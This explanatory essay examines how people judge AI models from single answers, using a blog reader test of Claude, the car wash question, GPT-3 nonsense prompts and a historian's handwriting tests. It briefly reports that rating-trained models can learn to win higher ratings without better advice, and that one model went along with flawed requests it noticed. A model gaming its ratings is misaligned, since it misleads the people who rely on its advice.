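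The asker warned that a "base" has a stricter meaning in this field than a "basis". In the hexagon, the two arrows of a base must be 120 degrees apart. The six arrows therefore fall into two groups of three, and both arrows of a base must come from the same group. Three arrows can't be divided into pairs, so the hexagon can't be divided into bases in the strict sense. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had confused the two words and answered no.

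The asker already had a proof that dealt with each family of root systems separately, but wanted one argument that covered them all. Opus 4.6's first answer worked out one family and included a claim that similar constructions would work for the others. The second answer relied on a textbook result that the asker could not find. It also seemed to prove the strict version of the statement, which is false for the hexagon.

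Another reader then started a new chat with the original question. This time Claude used Jack Edmonds's theorem that a set of arrows can be divided into h independent groups exactly when every part of the set that spans d dimensions contains at most h × d arrows. For the hexagon, h is 3 and a line contains only two of the arrows, so the condition holds. But Claude checked the condition family by family, which the asker had wanted to avoid.

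The asker suggested a follow-up, requesting a proof without separate cases and perhaps using Edmonds's theorem. The fourth answer gave one:

1. Every arrow on the positive side of a root system is a sum of certain basic arrows, and its height is the number of basic arrows in the sum. The h of a system is one more than its greatest height.
2. The arrows that lie in a smaller space form smaller root systems, each with its own h.
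3. A basic arrow of a smaller system has a height of at least 1 in the full system, so heights never fall when measured in the full system.
4. The h of a smaller system therefore can't exceed the h of the full one, and no part is too crowded.

The asker judged the argument valid and was "pleasantly surprised". The argument differed from a general proof they had found themselves, and they thought they might publish both and credit Claude. They still didn't think the exchange showed Claude to be more than a powerful but unreliable search engine, and they warned that its confident mistakes could badly mislead a student.

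### One answer or a whole conversation

Claude failed the root system question if only its first answer counts. Regular users in the thread thought this was the wrong way to judge it. One said they expected to spend 10 to 40 turns on a subject like Proto-Semitic, questioning Claude's assumptions as they went. Another reader drafted a similar objection to the whole test but dropped it after Opus 4.6 replied that the objection missed the spirit of the exercise.

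The objection was stronger than that reader came to believe, because people do use these systems in conversation. But a long conversation also tests the user. Some follow-ups, such as asking what a technical term means, need no expertise, but others depend on noticing that something is wrong. The Proto-Semitic asker could have challenged Claude's evidence only because they knew that linguists disputed the method, and the mathematician turned down three answers that a student might have accepted. A retired energy researcher thought language models would have saved them days of work on unfamiliar subjects, but wrote that the trick would be in seeing "Wait a minute, that's not right."

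The first answer is therefore the better guide to what people get outside their own field, where they can't correct mistakes, while the conversation better shows what a specialist can get done at work. Alexander was sensible here to require a record of both, so readers of the root system exchange can see which ideas came from Claude and which from the asker.

Conversations also have a weakness that the regular users didn't mention. A user who keeps pushing until an answer seems right may end up with one that matches their own view, as may have happened with the retirement contributions.

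### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Much of the criticism in the thread concerned plain mistakes, but some of it can be explained by experts' tendency to disagree. Some readers attributed the complaints to this tendency. One quoted a saying that ten doctors have eleven opinions, and another said that experts always object to what an answer emphasises.

Someone asked for an explanation of C\*-algebras, which are structures that mathematicians use in quantum mechanics and elsewhere. A reader with a PhD in the subject complained of both an error and an omission in Claude's answer. Claude wrote that every commutative C\*-algebra consists of the continuous functions on some compact space, which is true only of those that contain a unit, an element that behaves like the number 1. The continuous functions on the number line that fade to zero in both directions are a counterexample, since they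 form a commutative C\*-algebra with no unit. The reader was also disappointed that Claude had left out a distinction important in their own subfield. Another commenter compared this second complaint to asking what a car is and then complaining that the answer didn't cover turbochargers. The commenter was probably right, since the question had asked only for an introduction.

Readers could settle several other complaints by looking something up. Claude had told one person that everyone alive before 1400 BC was an ancestor either of everybody alive today or of nobody. Two readers pointed out that the paper Claude cited gives that date for the most recent ancestor whom everybody shares. The answer about on-call pay contradicted a public handbook.

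The Proto-Semitic complaint is closer to a disagreement among experts, because "converging" has no exact meaning. But anyone can count the studies, and there was only one from each of two disciplines. A defender who blamed expert disagreement would need to find an expert who thinks the evidence does converge, and nobody in that exchange named one.

An asker can also disagree with specialists in the field. Someone who asked about gravity at the edge of the galaxy marked Claude down for never considering the star's own gravitational field, while acknowledging that astronomers never consider it either. A specialist's answer to the same question would have helped in all these cases. If the asker had made the same complaints about the specialist's answer, ordinary disagreement would be a good explanation.

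### Google's free answers

One commenter put some of the questions into Google and posted the AI summaries that appeared above the search results. They wanted to show that people who are unimpressed by AI "probably do experience it quite often", because they see these summaries whenever they search.

On Proto-Semitic, the free summary was much like Claude's answer. It also gave the Levant, in even more confident terms, stating that "modern consensus" had moved there. It did mention archaeology, though. The gap was wider when a student asked for five books on Finnish political parties and technology. Claude found five that appeared to exist, with some errors in the details, while Google offered one book, a student paper and three sets of reports.

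The comparison is a reasonable objection to part of Alexander's theory. Someone who reads an overconfident summary of a subject they know, and distrusts AI because of it, has noticed a fault that Claude's paid answer also had. But a few summaries can't show how large the gap between free and paid models is, especially since nobody graded the answers side by side.

### What surprise measures

Alexander asked readers whether the answers surprised them. This suits his theory, which is about what sceptics expect, but surprise is a poor measure of what the model can do. One reader who asked a neuroscience question called the response "definitely a good answer", but it only matched the best they had expected, so it did not surprise them. Other people were impressed by an explanation of why we see only one side of the moon, though one commenter pointed out that a model from 2024 could have given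 it.

An answer can also be surprising because it is wrong. One reader asked how likely it was that similarities between Welsh and the ancient Semitic languages were due to chance. Claude took the idea of a link so seriously that a commenter who had expected it to dismiss a crackpot theory was "shocked". Another reader found that Claude had worked out the low probability that unrelated languages would share so many features, and had mistaken it for the probability that the similarities were due to chance.

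Those two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that 5% of unrelated pairs of languages share this many features, and that only one pair in 1,000 has a hidden historical link. Among 1,000 pairs, about 50 will match by chance and at most one because of a link. Chance then explains about 98% of the matches, even though any one match looked unlikely.

Surprise can also fade once someone checks the answer. A reader who had asked about multiple sclerosis thought Claude's reply was much better than the one from the free version of ChatGPT, which had reached the opposite conclusion. After looking into it further, the reader was no longer sure which was correct.

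### Who asked, who relayed and who judged

The questions came from volunteers among one blog's readers, some of whom already paid for AI. One, who worked at a hedge fund, subscribed to both Gemini and ChatGPT. Several ignored Alexander's request for moderately hard questions. The person who asked about stable matchings deliberately chose something at the limit of what the field knows, so Claude's failure is weak evidence of how it handles everyday questions. The law student's question came from a class exercise that was meant to be tricky, and it mistakenly asked only for federal cases when some of the best ones came from the state's courts.

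Alexander expected the model to do well, and he and the other relayers chose which questions to run. One of them asked Claude which of the unanswered questions it would like to try, and relayed some of those. Another reworded a political question before sending it. The thread's results also come from several slightly different set-ups, since one relayer's Claude had been told that its user had a physics degree and another relayer left out the instruction to search.

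The judges all knew that the answers came from an AI, which could have made sceptics harsher and enthusiasts more generous. They used no common scale, though one reader suggested that they should. No human answered the same questions under the same conditions. The person who asked about Proto-Semitic was confident they could do better with an hour on Google Scholar, but didn't try it. The most useful verdicts came from people who already had their own answer, like the rocket designer and the mathematician.

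### Who changed their mind

The exercise convinced some readers, although one commenter who loved it had predicted that it wouldn't convince anybody. The programmer with the path problem had tried several AI models without success, and concluded from Claude's answer that the best ones were more advanced than one would think from the free versions. The person who asked about rifle cartridges had described themselves as between a sceptic and an adopter. Claude missed the recent study that settles the question, but it found older sources they hadn't seen, and they decided that it was "too useful to ignore". The mathematics PhD student had given up a paid subscription to Gemini and was now considering ChatGPT, whose answer to the same question was much better than Claude's.

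These changes were modest, and most came from people already open to persuasion. The person who asked about Proto-Semitic, who was closer to the kind of sceptic Alexander had in mind, still thought the answer was "crappy".

The most careful test of his theory came from a reader who had asked the free version of Grok about plant consciousness. The paid version of Claude gave such a better answer that the reader called the result "genuinely a surprise". But they realised that the two models also came from different companies, so they put the question to the free version of Claude. Its answer was about as good, and the reader went back to their earlier view that the gap between free and paid models is too small to explain why people disagree about AI.

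## Viral failures and what they depended on

In the same week as Alexander's test, a far easier question spread across social media: if your car needs washing and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user named Kévin, who put it to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. All four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, where a common view was that language models can't work out things people take for granted.

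### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Each of those four replies was a single attempt. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models for Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service. He first asked each model once, and 11 chose to drive. He then asked each one ten times. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

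The repeat runs showed that a screenshot of a model's first answer could make it look better or worse than it was. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run, but for a strange reason: it argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs, but wrongly concluded each time that the user should walk. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right in six of ten runs.

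Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive, which is about as good as GPT-5 and better than most of the models. Respondents only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so most of those who chose to walk were probably not paying attention. Their answers are not good evidence that more than a quarter of adults would really go to a car wash without their car.

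Later polls on Opper's site also favoured walking. In one, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose to walk and 12 to drive. In another with the same title, walking got 36 of 49 votes. One of those 36 votes came from GLM-5, which had answered correctly in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs.

### Why the models chose to walk

Nearly all the wrong answers in Wunderlich's test cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distance and the car each affected the answer. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. From these probabilities they calculated a score that is positive when a model favours "walk" and negative when it favours "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same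 for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

A model that treated the car as essential would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance, so its score would stay negative and hardly change. None of the seven models behaved like this. As the distance grew, the score fell similarly for the car wash and the coffee shop, but the car wash score was lower by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car counted against walking, but a short enough distance could outweigh it. The six models that failed switched from walking to driving at distances that ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres.

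The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive on all six wordings of the question. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the car lowered it by about 2.5. The resulting score of roughly −1.6 makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". The model was right because it had little preference for walking anywhere. In Wunderlich's test, which used a shorter distance and required a written reason, the same model chose to drive only once in ten runs.

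### Results from the summer of 2026

A model can also do well on such questions by learning that the more laborious option is usually correct. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden condition and reverses the right answer. For example, one edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry.

They tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time when the condition applied, but in 18% of its answers to the edited versions it acted as if the condition were still there. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the condition applied and made the same mistake in 31% of its answers to the edited versions. The human raters' figures were 96% and 10%, but these are somewhat too favorable because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the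 two versions apart better than the raters did, and the difference was slight.

Questions like the original, in which some object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. The ten models got an average of 73% of them right, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of hidden condition. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of them right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

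*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,145 related questions, such as how to carry water in a slotted spoon or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. However, the researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it had passed, so the result shows that such traps are easy to construct, but not how often people run into them. A more informative finding is that GLM-5.1 often noticed that something was wrong but went along with the request in 86% of those cases.

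Companies have released stronger models since July, and the original question is now so well known that new models may have been trained on the answer. Paired questions help to detect this. A model that has only memorised "drive" will also recommend driving to someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

### Karpathy's two groups

Some of the viral videos showed people asking ChatGPT's voice mode about the car wash. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, used these videos to explain why people disagree so strongly about AI. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his thread.

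Karpathy described two groups. The first had tried the free version of ChatGPT, often the year before, or its voice mode, and formed their opinion from its silly mistakes. The second paid for the latest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and had watched them finish work that would normally take days. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real but talking past each other.

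Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although many people assume that the version they can talk to must be the most advanced. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the end of its training data, which would place it in the era of GPT-4o. Models are unreliable about such details, but Karpathy also thought that OpenAI had neglected the voice mode. He attributed this largely to business customers paying more for programming agents, where most of the development effort goes. There is probably also a technical reason, since a spoken conversation needs an almost immediate reply, which leaves little time for the long reasoning that newer models rely on. As with Knuth's questions in 2023, the failures were real, but the company already had a better model.

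The car wash question fits this account only partly. The models that never got it right in Wunderlich's test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were neither old nor weak at the time. But he left every model on its default settings, which for some may have meant little reasoning before the answer.

Karpathy also argued in his thread that even people who pay $200 a month may not notice much progress if they mostly want help with searching, writing or everyday advice, because the largest gains have come in technical work. This could be why Alexander's reader found little difference between the free and paid versions of Claude on plant consciousness.

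### Training on answers that a program can check

The technical gains come largely from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The program can check code by running automatic tests, and mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one. Developers can run this process on an enormous number of attempts without anyone reading them.

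No program can reliably check whether an essay is moving or whether someone should leave their job. Developers have to use human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, or ratings from another model, which may be wrong. A model trained on either can also learn to get higher ratings without giving better advice. Its abilities therefore become uneven, depending on what is easy to check and what developers consider worth the effort.

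The second factor matters for the car wash question because a program could easily check the answer. Models presumably did badly on it because nobody had trained them on thousands of errands, and few customers would have paid for the improvement.

The way models have improved offers some evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress. Progress on three sped up when companies began to release reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it also involves writing code. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, ability is uneven even within programming. But the analysis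 doesn't measure writing or advice, so it can't show how much more slowly those have improved.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. But they also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly.

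### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

People were arguing about this kind of failure before ChatGPT existed. In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an article in The Economist about questions he and David Bender had asked GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered a question about the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt. Hofstadter concluded that the model had a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its impressive surface.

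LessWrong forum user rictic replied with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Before asking any questions, rictic told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. With this instruction, GPT-3 could often reject absurd questions and still answer ordinary ones.

The trick dated from 2020, when Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has and got the answer "one". Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the model wasn't trying to be right. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and after a list of questions with straightforward answers, the most likely continuation was another such answer. Cammarata added an introduction that allowed the AI to say "yo be real", and it began to do so.

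*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial of this approach. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Some mistakes came from the examples in the prompt. Both examples that began with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 then rejected a question about how a hard drive works. It accepted the question once the prompt also included sensible examples that began with "How". Another example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then rejected every sensible question about rainbows in Hawaii.

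Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was detecting unusual questions rather than nonsensical ones. Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", to the prompt and posted every question he asked with it. When asked whether there are as many muses as planets, GPT-3 labelled the question nonsense, although it has an answer. It gave the "I don't know" response when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

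Another objection, from a commenter on rictic's post, was that the instruction made the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare, so an unwarned model might start by giving a question a one in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, while a warned model might start at one in three. To become 80% confident that the question is nonsense, the unwarned model needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000. The warned model needs to multiply them by only eight, and a crude clue might be enough, such as two words that rarely appear together. The figures are guesses, but the point is sound. Hofstadter and Bender had tested whether GPT-3 would notice nonsense without help, while rictic had tested whether it could recognise nonsense when told to look for it.

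Other commenters reported that ChatGPT, which came out later that year, handled Hofstadter's examples without special instruction. One also pointed out that the Channel question wasn't complete nonsense, because an asylum seeker had once walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours. Hofstadter later changed his view of the technology. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records the change and notes that many people had treated him as an authority while he was dismissive.

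### When failure shows that a model can't do something

The car wash question is a good test of Gwern's principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Wunderlich wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that failed every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo asked the same model about a car wash 100 metres away, with several additions to the prompt. One was STAR, a method for preparing interview answers, which made the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up with the newer Sonnet 4.6.

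| Model | What the prompt added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | The role, plus facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | The role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |
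| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR alone | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside either of two longer prompts | 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 |

Wunderlich was therefore wrong about at least this model. Its thirty consecutive failures across two tests depended on the prompt, though they looked like inability. After the model recommended walking, Jo also asked it how the car would get washed. With nothing else added to the prompt, it corrected itself in 19 cases out of 20. The question is a strong hint, but it would hardly have worked on a model that had no information about where a car has to be. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their traps. When they removed the misleading details and asked about the underlying facts, the models usually answered correctly.

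Repeating a prompt can only show how often that prompt works, and even ten failures in ten tries are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. If the tester has turned off randomness, repetition adds almost nothing. A comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes cases in which GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer every time with randomness off, although choosing the best of several random replies would nearly always have produced the right one.

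Repeated failure becomes good evidence of inability when testers vary the things that might be causing it, such as the wording, the examples, the time allowed for reasoning and the tools. The evidence is stronger if the testers are skilled and want the model to succeed. If a model has an ability, and each of ten very different prompts has an even chance of bringing it out, all ten will fail only about once in a thousand times. Real prompts resemble each other, so ten failures are weaker evidence than this suggests, but as failures accumulate, inability eventually becomes the best explanation. Gwern is right that inability is never proved, but someone who blames the prompt for every failure, however many prompts people have tried, makes their belief in the model untestable.

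A failure with one simple prompt is still good evidence of what people get when they use that prompt. Most people who ask about a car wash will not add an interview method to the question, and without one Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero.

Successes need checking too, because a prompt can produce right answers by pushing the model towards one option. Li and colleagues tried an instruction to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1 did about as well as before when the hidden condition applied, but when the condition didn't apply, the model wrongly acted as if it did more often, by 31 percentage points. Jo used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so a general push towards driving could account for some of the improvement. The replies suggest that this isn't the main reason, because the model had described the task as something to do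 with the car in all 17 successes with the role and STAR, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

### What people infer from one answer

People who see a model fail usually draw conclusions about other things it might do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

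For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where a change was more likely, and later to predict how people would react to new pairs. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Viral failures are mostly wrong answers to easy questions, so they may affect opinions more than right answers to equally easy questions would.

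These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic problems, and it will always be right. The same user may assume that the second model can do all three. If they give it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

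To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers had to decide how much mistakes matter. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and avoiding a wrong one is worth α. Someone who thinks the model has a probability p of being right can expect p from using it and α(1 − p) from not using it. They should use it if p is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as BERT predicted them, matched the models' answers. With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, and the much weaker Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. With the 99% threshold, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. The researchers concluded that people become overconfident about the more capable models when mistakes have serious consequences.

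The reversal is weak evidence because it is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted expectations. All eight models' low scores are more striking. With the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would have given those questions roughly a 60% chance of a right answer. But the participants had seen only one other answer, and they weren't specialists who had spent an evening with the model. People's expectations may also have changed since 2024.

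### Why an easy question predicts less about a model

Judging people by their mistakes on easy questions is usually reasonable. People tend to learn skills in a similar order, so someone who can't add probably can't do calculus either. Almost every adult knows from experience that a car stays where its driver left it. If an adult seriously planned to walk to a car wash to get their car washed, others would have good reason to worry about the rest of their judgement.

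Models don't acquire skills in that order. They learn first from text, in which people rarely state what everyone knows, and then from tasks that developers choose partly because a program can check them. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 worked out which position Claire was playing after a series of swaps in a football team, but failed on an almost identical question about Alice. The gaps can be much larger. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the 14-page proof for the even case of Knuth's problem, while the standard GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of Li and colleagues' car-wash-type questions right.

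A failure on an easy question is still some evidence of how a model compares with others, since Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to avoid more of their traps. It is also a good guide to how the model will do on closely related tasks. In a broader test of 14 models, Li and colleagues found that questions in which an object had to be at the destination were the hardest kind for 12 of them. Someone who has watched a model recommend walking to the car wash should check its advice about taking a bicycle to the repair shop, but has learned very little about whether it can find a bug in a program.

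## A historian's test of handwriting transcription

Some successes are much harder to notice than an obvious mistake like walking to a car wash. In October 2025 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, was trying out an unreleased Google model when he found that it had correctly worked out, or guessed, the weight of some sugar sold in Albany, New York, in 1758. He described the result in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* (2025) on his site, Generative History. He had been measuring how well models read old handwriting since 2024, so he could also compare this one with its predecessors.

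### Why ledgers are hard to transcribe

Historians photograph far more pages in archives than they can read, and they can't search the photographs until someone types out the text. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a student assistant transcribes five to seven pages a day. Specialised software such as Transkribus works well once it has trained on at least 75 perfectly transcribed pages of one person's handwriting, but few historians have enough pages in a single hand to make this worthwhile.

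A language model reads handwriting partly by predicting likely words. This helps with ordinary words, but it also makes the model more likely to correct a clerk's spelling, such as "rugg". Prediction helps little with names, dates and sums of money, because the rest of a letter may not show whether its author wrote 1762 or 1782.

A ledger consists almost entirely of such details. A customer could have bought 30 gallons of rum or 80, at any price. Humphries had found that earlier models could read some of the names and goods in ledgers but became "utterly lost on the numbers".

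### Counting the errors

The usual measure is the character error rate, or CER. It is the number of characters that a transcription gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate, or WER, does the same for whole words.

Suppose a letter mentions "a bill for 339 dollars", which has five words and 22 characters, counting spaces. A model that reads the sum as 331 gets one character wrong, so its CER is 1/22, or 4.5%, and its WER is 20%. A model that writes "A Bill for 339 dollars" gets two characters wrong, for a CER of 9% and a WER of 40%. The second transcription scores twice as badly, although only the first would mislead a historian.

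Humphries therefore reports two versions of each rate. The strict version counts every difference, and the modified version ignores capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents. The modified version gives the second transcription a perfect score.

He and his colleague Lianne Leddy had put together 50 English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in total. The documents were in dozens of hands, ranging from nearly illiterate scrawl to formal clerks' writing. The two historians tried to choose documents outside models' training data, though they couldn't be certain because companies don't publish it.

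### Five documents in October

Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, occasionally showed users two answers and asked which was better. Humphries sometimes had to resubmit a page 30 times or more before this happened, and he kept hitting usage limits. He got through only five documents, totaling just over 1,000 words, and tried to choose ones with the worst handwriting and spelling.

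The new model had a strict CER of 1.7%, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. The new model's modified CER was 0.56%, or about one wrong character in 180. Humphries concluded that the model had reached the level of human experts.

The improvement is more convincing than the comparison with experts, because nobody had asked people to transcribe the same documents. For professionals, Humphries relied on transcription services' promise to get 99% of words right, which they make only for clear handwriting. The model came close to that on the modified count, with a WER of 1.22%, but its strict WER was 6.5%. For non-professionals, he cited a WER of 4–10%, a range that he and his colleagues had earlier given for people transcribing speech. The one study they found of people transcribing historical manuscripts reported a WER of 35–43%, but it used an uncommon Italian script.

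### One loaf of sugar

Humphries then uploaded a page that was not in the set. It came from a merchant's daybook, a running record of sales, which a Dutch clerk had kept in irregular English. The model got every number right, but it changed one line. The clerk had written:

To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1

In place of "145", the model wrote "14 lb 5 oz". Humphries had told it to copy the text exactly, so this was an error. It added seven characters to a line of 32, which is a CER of 22%. But the weight was right. Merchants sold sugar in hard cones, called loaves, and charged by the pound. The price here was 1 shilling and 4 pence a pound, and the total was 19 shillings and 1 penny. With 12 pence to the shilling, the calculation is:

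1. The price is 12 + 4 = 16 pence a pound.
2. The total is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence.
3. The weight is 229 ÷ 16 = 14 5/16 pounds.
4. A pound has 16 ounces, so this is 14 pounds 5 ounces.

A weight of 145 pounds would have cost more than £9.

An automatic score would have recorded only the seven extra characters. Humphries saw what they meant because he read the errors himself and knew how merchants sold sugar. General benchmarks were unlikely to reveal this ability because the standard tests of reading tables used printed documents.

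The historian thought the model must have realised that the number was a weight and worked backwards from the total to split up the digits. He called this "genuine, human-like, expert level reasoning".

A reader suggested a simpler explanation. The gap between the 4 and the 5 looked slightly wider than the one between the 1 and the 4, so a model that reads images more accurately might simply have read "14 5". If its training data included other ledgers that give the weight of a sugar loaf in pounds and ounces, it would probably have added "lb" and "oz" without doing any arithmetic. The page also has a tiny mark above the 1 that may stand for pounds. Even a blind guess could have been right, because there are few sensible ways to read three digits as a weight. The model had also filled out the clerk's shorthand elsewhere on the page, expanding a price of "2/" to "2/0".

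Humphries refreshed AI Studio hundreds of times but never got the unreleased model to read that page again, so the evidence for reasoning at that point was a single answer.

### Reasoning or a likely completion

Repeating the test can rule out luck, but to tell arithmetic from a likely completion, a tester would have to alter the page so that the two lead to different answers. For example, the digits could be evenly spaced and the total changed to £9 13s 4d, the cost of 145 lb. A model that used the total should write "145 lb", while one that relied on typical ledgers might still write "14 lb 5 oz". Another version could leave out the price and the total. If the model gave the same weight just as often, it could not have been working out the weight from those figures.

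Humphries ran several related tests, though not these exact ones, after Google DeepMind gave him early access to Gemini 3, which turned out to be the mystery model. *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025) reports the results. With the original instructions, the newer version nearly always wrote "14 5", as it should have. When Humphries asked it to clarify the text and standardise the units, it gave the right weight 20 times out of 20. Luck is very unlikely to explain that result, but the text still had the gap between the digits, and the new instructions asked for units.

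Another line on the page recorded half a gallon of cordial for 2 shillings and 9 pence. Gemini added the correct price per gallon, 5 shillings and 6 pence. This is better evidence of arithmetic, because that price appeared nowhere on the page.

For the hardest test, Leddy wrote out a page of six entries in an invented currency with four units. Each entry lacked a price, a quantity or a total, and the model also had to work out how many of each unit made up the next. Humphries gave the page to three models 25 times each. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but mainly because the other two had trouble reading the page.

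Humphries therefore gave GPT-5.1 a typed copy. The model worked out the currency and five of the six missing items but kept failing on a loaf of sugar. Dividing the total by the price gave 10.5, so the loaf weighed ten and a half pounds, but GPT-5.1 answered either "1 loaf" or "10.5 loaves". Gemini 3 got this right every time, on both the handwritten and the typed page. It couldn't have read the weight off the page or remembered it from a real ledger, so the test is good evidence that Gemini 3 could infer a weight from a price, but it doesn't show that the earlier version did so in October.

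GPT-5.1 may also have been better at this than Humphries thought. On the original daybook page, it misread the price as 1 shilling and 3 pence and gave the weight as 15¼ pounds, explaining that it had inferred the weight from the price and total. Humphries thought the logic was faulty because the figures didn't match exactly. But 15¼ pounds at 15 pence comes to 228¾ pence, which rounds to the page's total of 229 pence. GPT-5.1 had apparently calculated correctly from a misread price, so checking a ledger's arithmetic can make a misreading look correct.

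Humphries concluded more broadly that Gemini 3 had developed something like symbolic reasoning and a coherent model of the historical world. He acknowledged that his sample was very small and that nobody could know what was happening inside the model. His tests measure whether the model gets the right answer, which several internal processes could produce.

### Results after release

Humphries reported in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025) that he and Leddy ran all 50 documents through the released model ten times each in November. The table shows the result beside his figures for other systems, including two 2026 models whose scores he later gave in reply to a reader.

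| System | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, without extra training | about 8% | about 20% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Unreleased Gemini model, five documents | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.56% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| OpenAI's model in November 2025 | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
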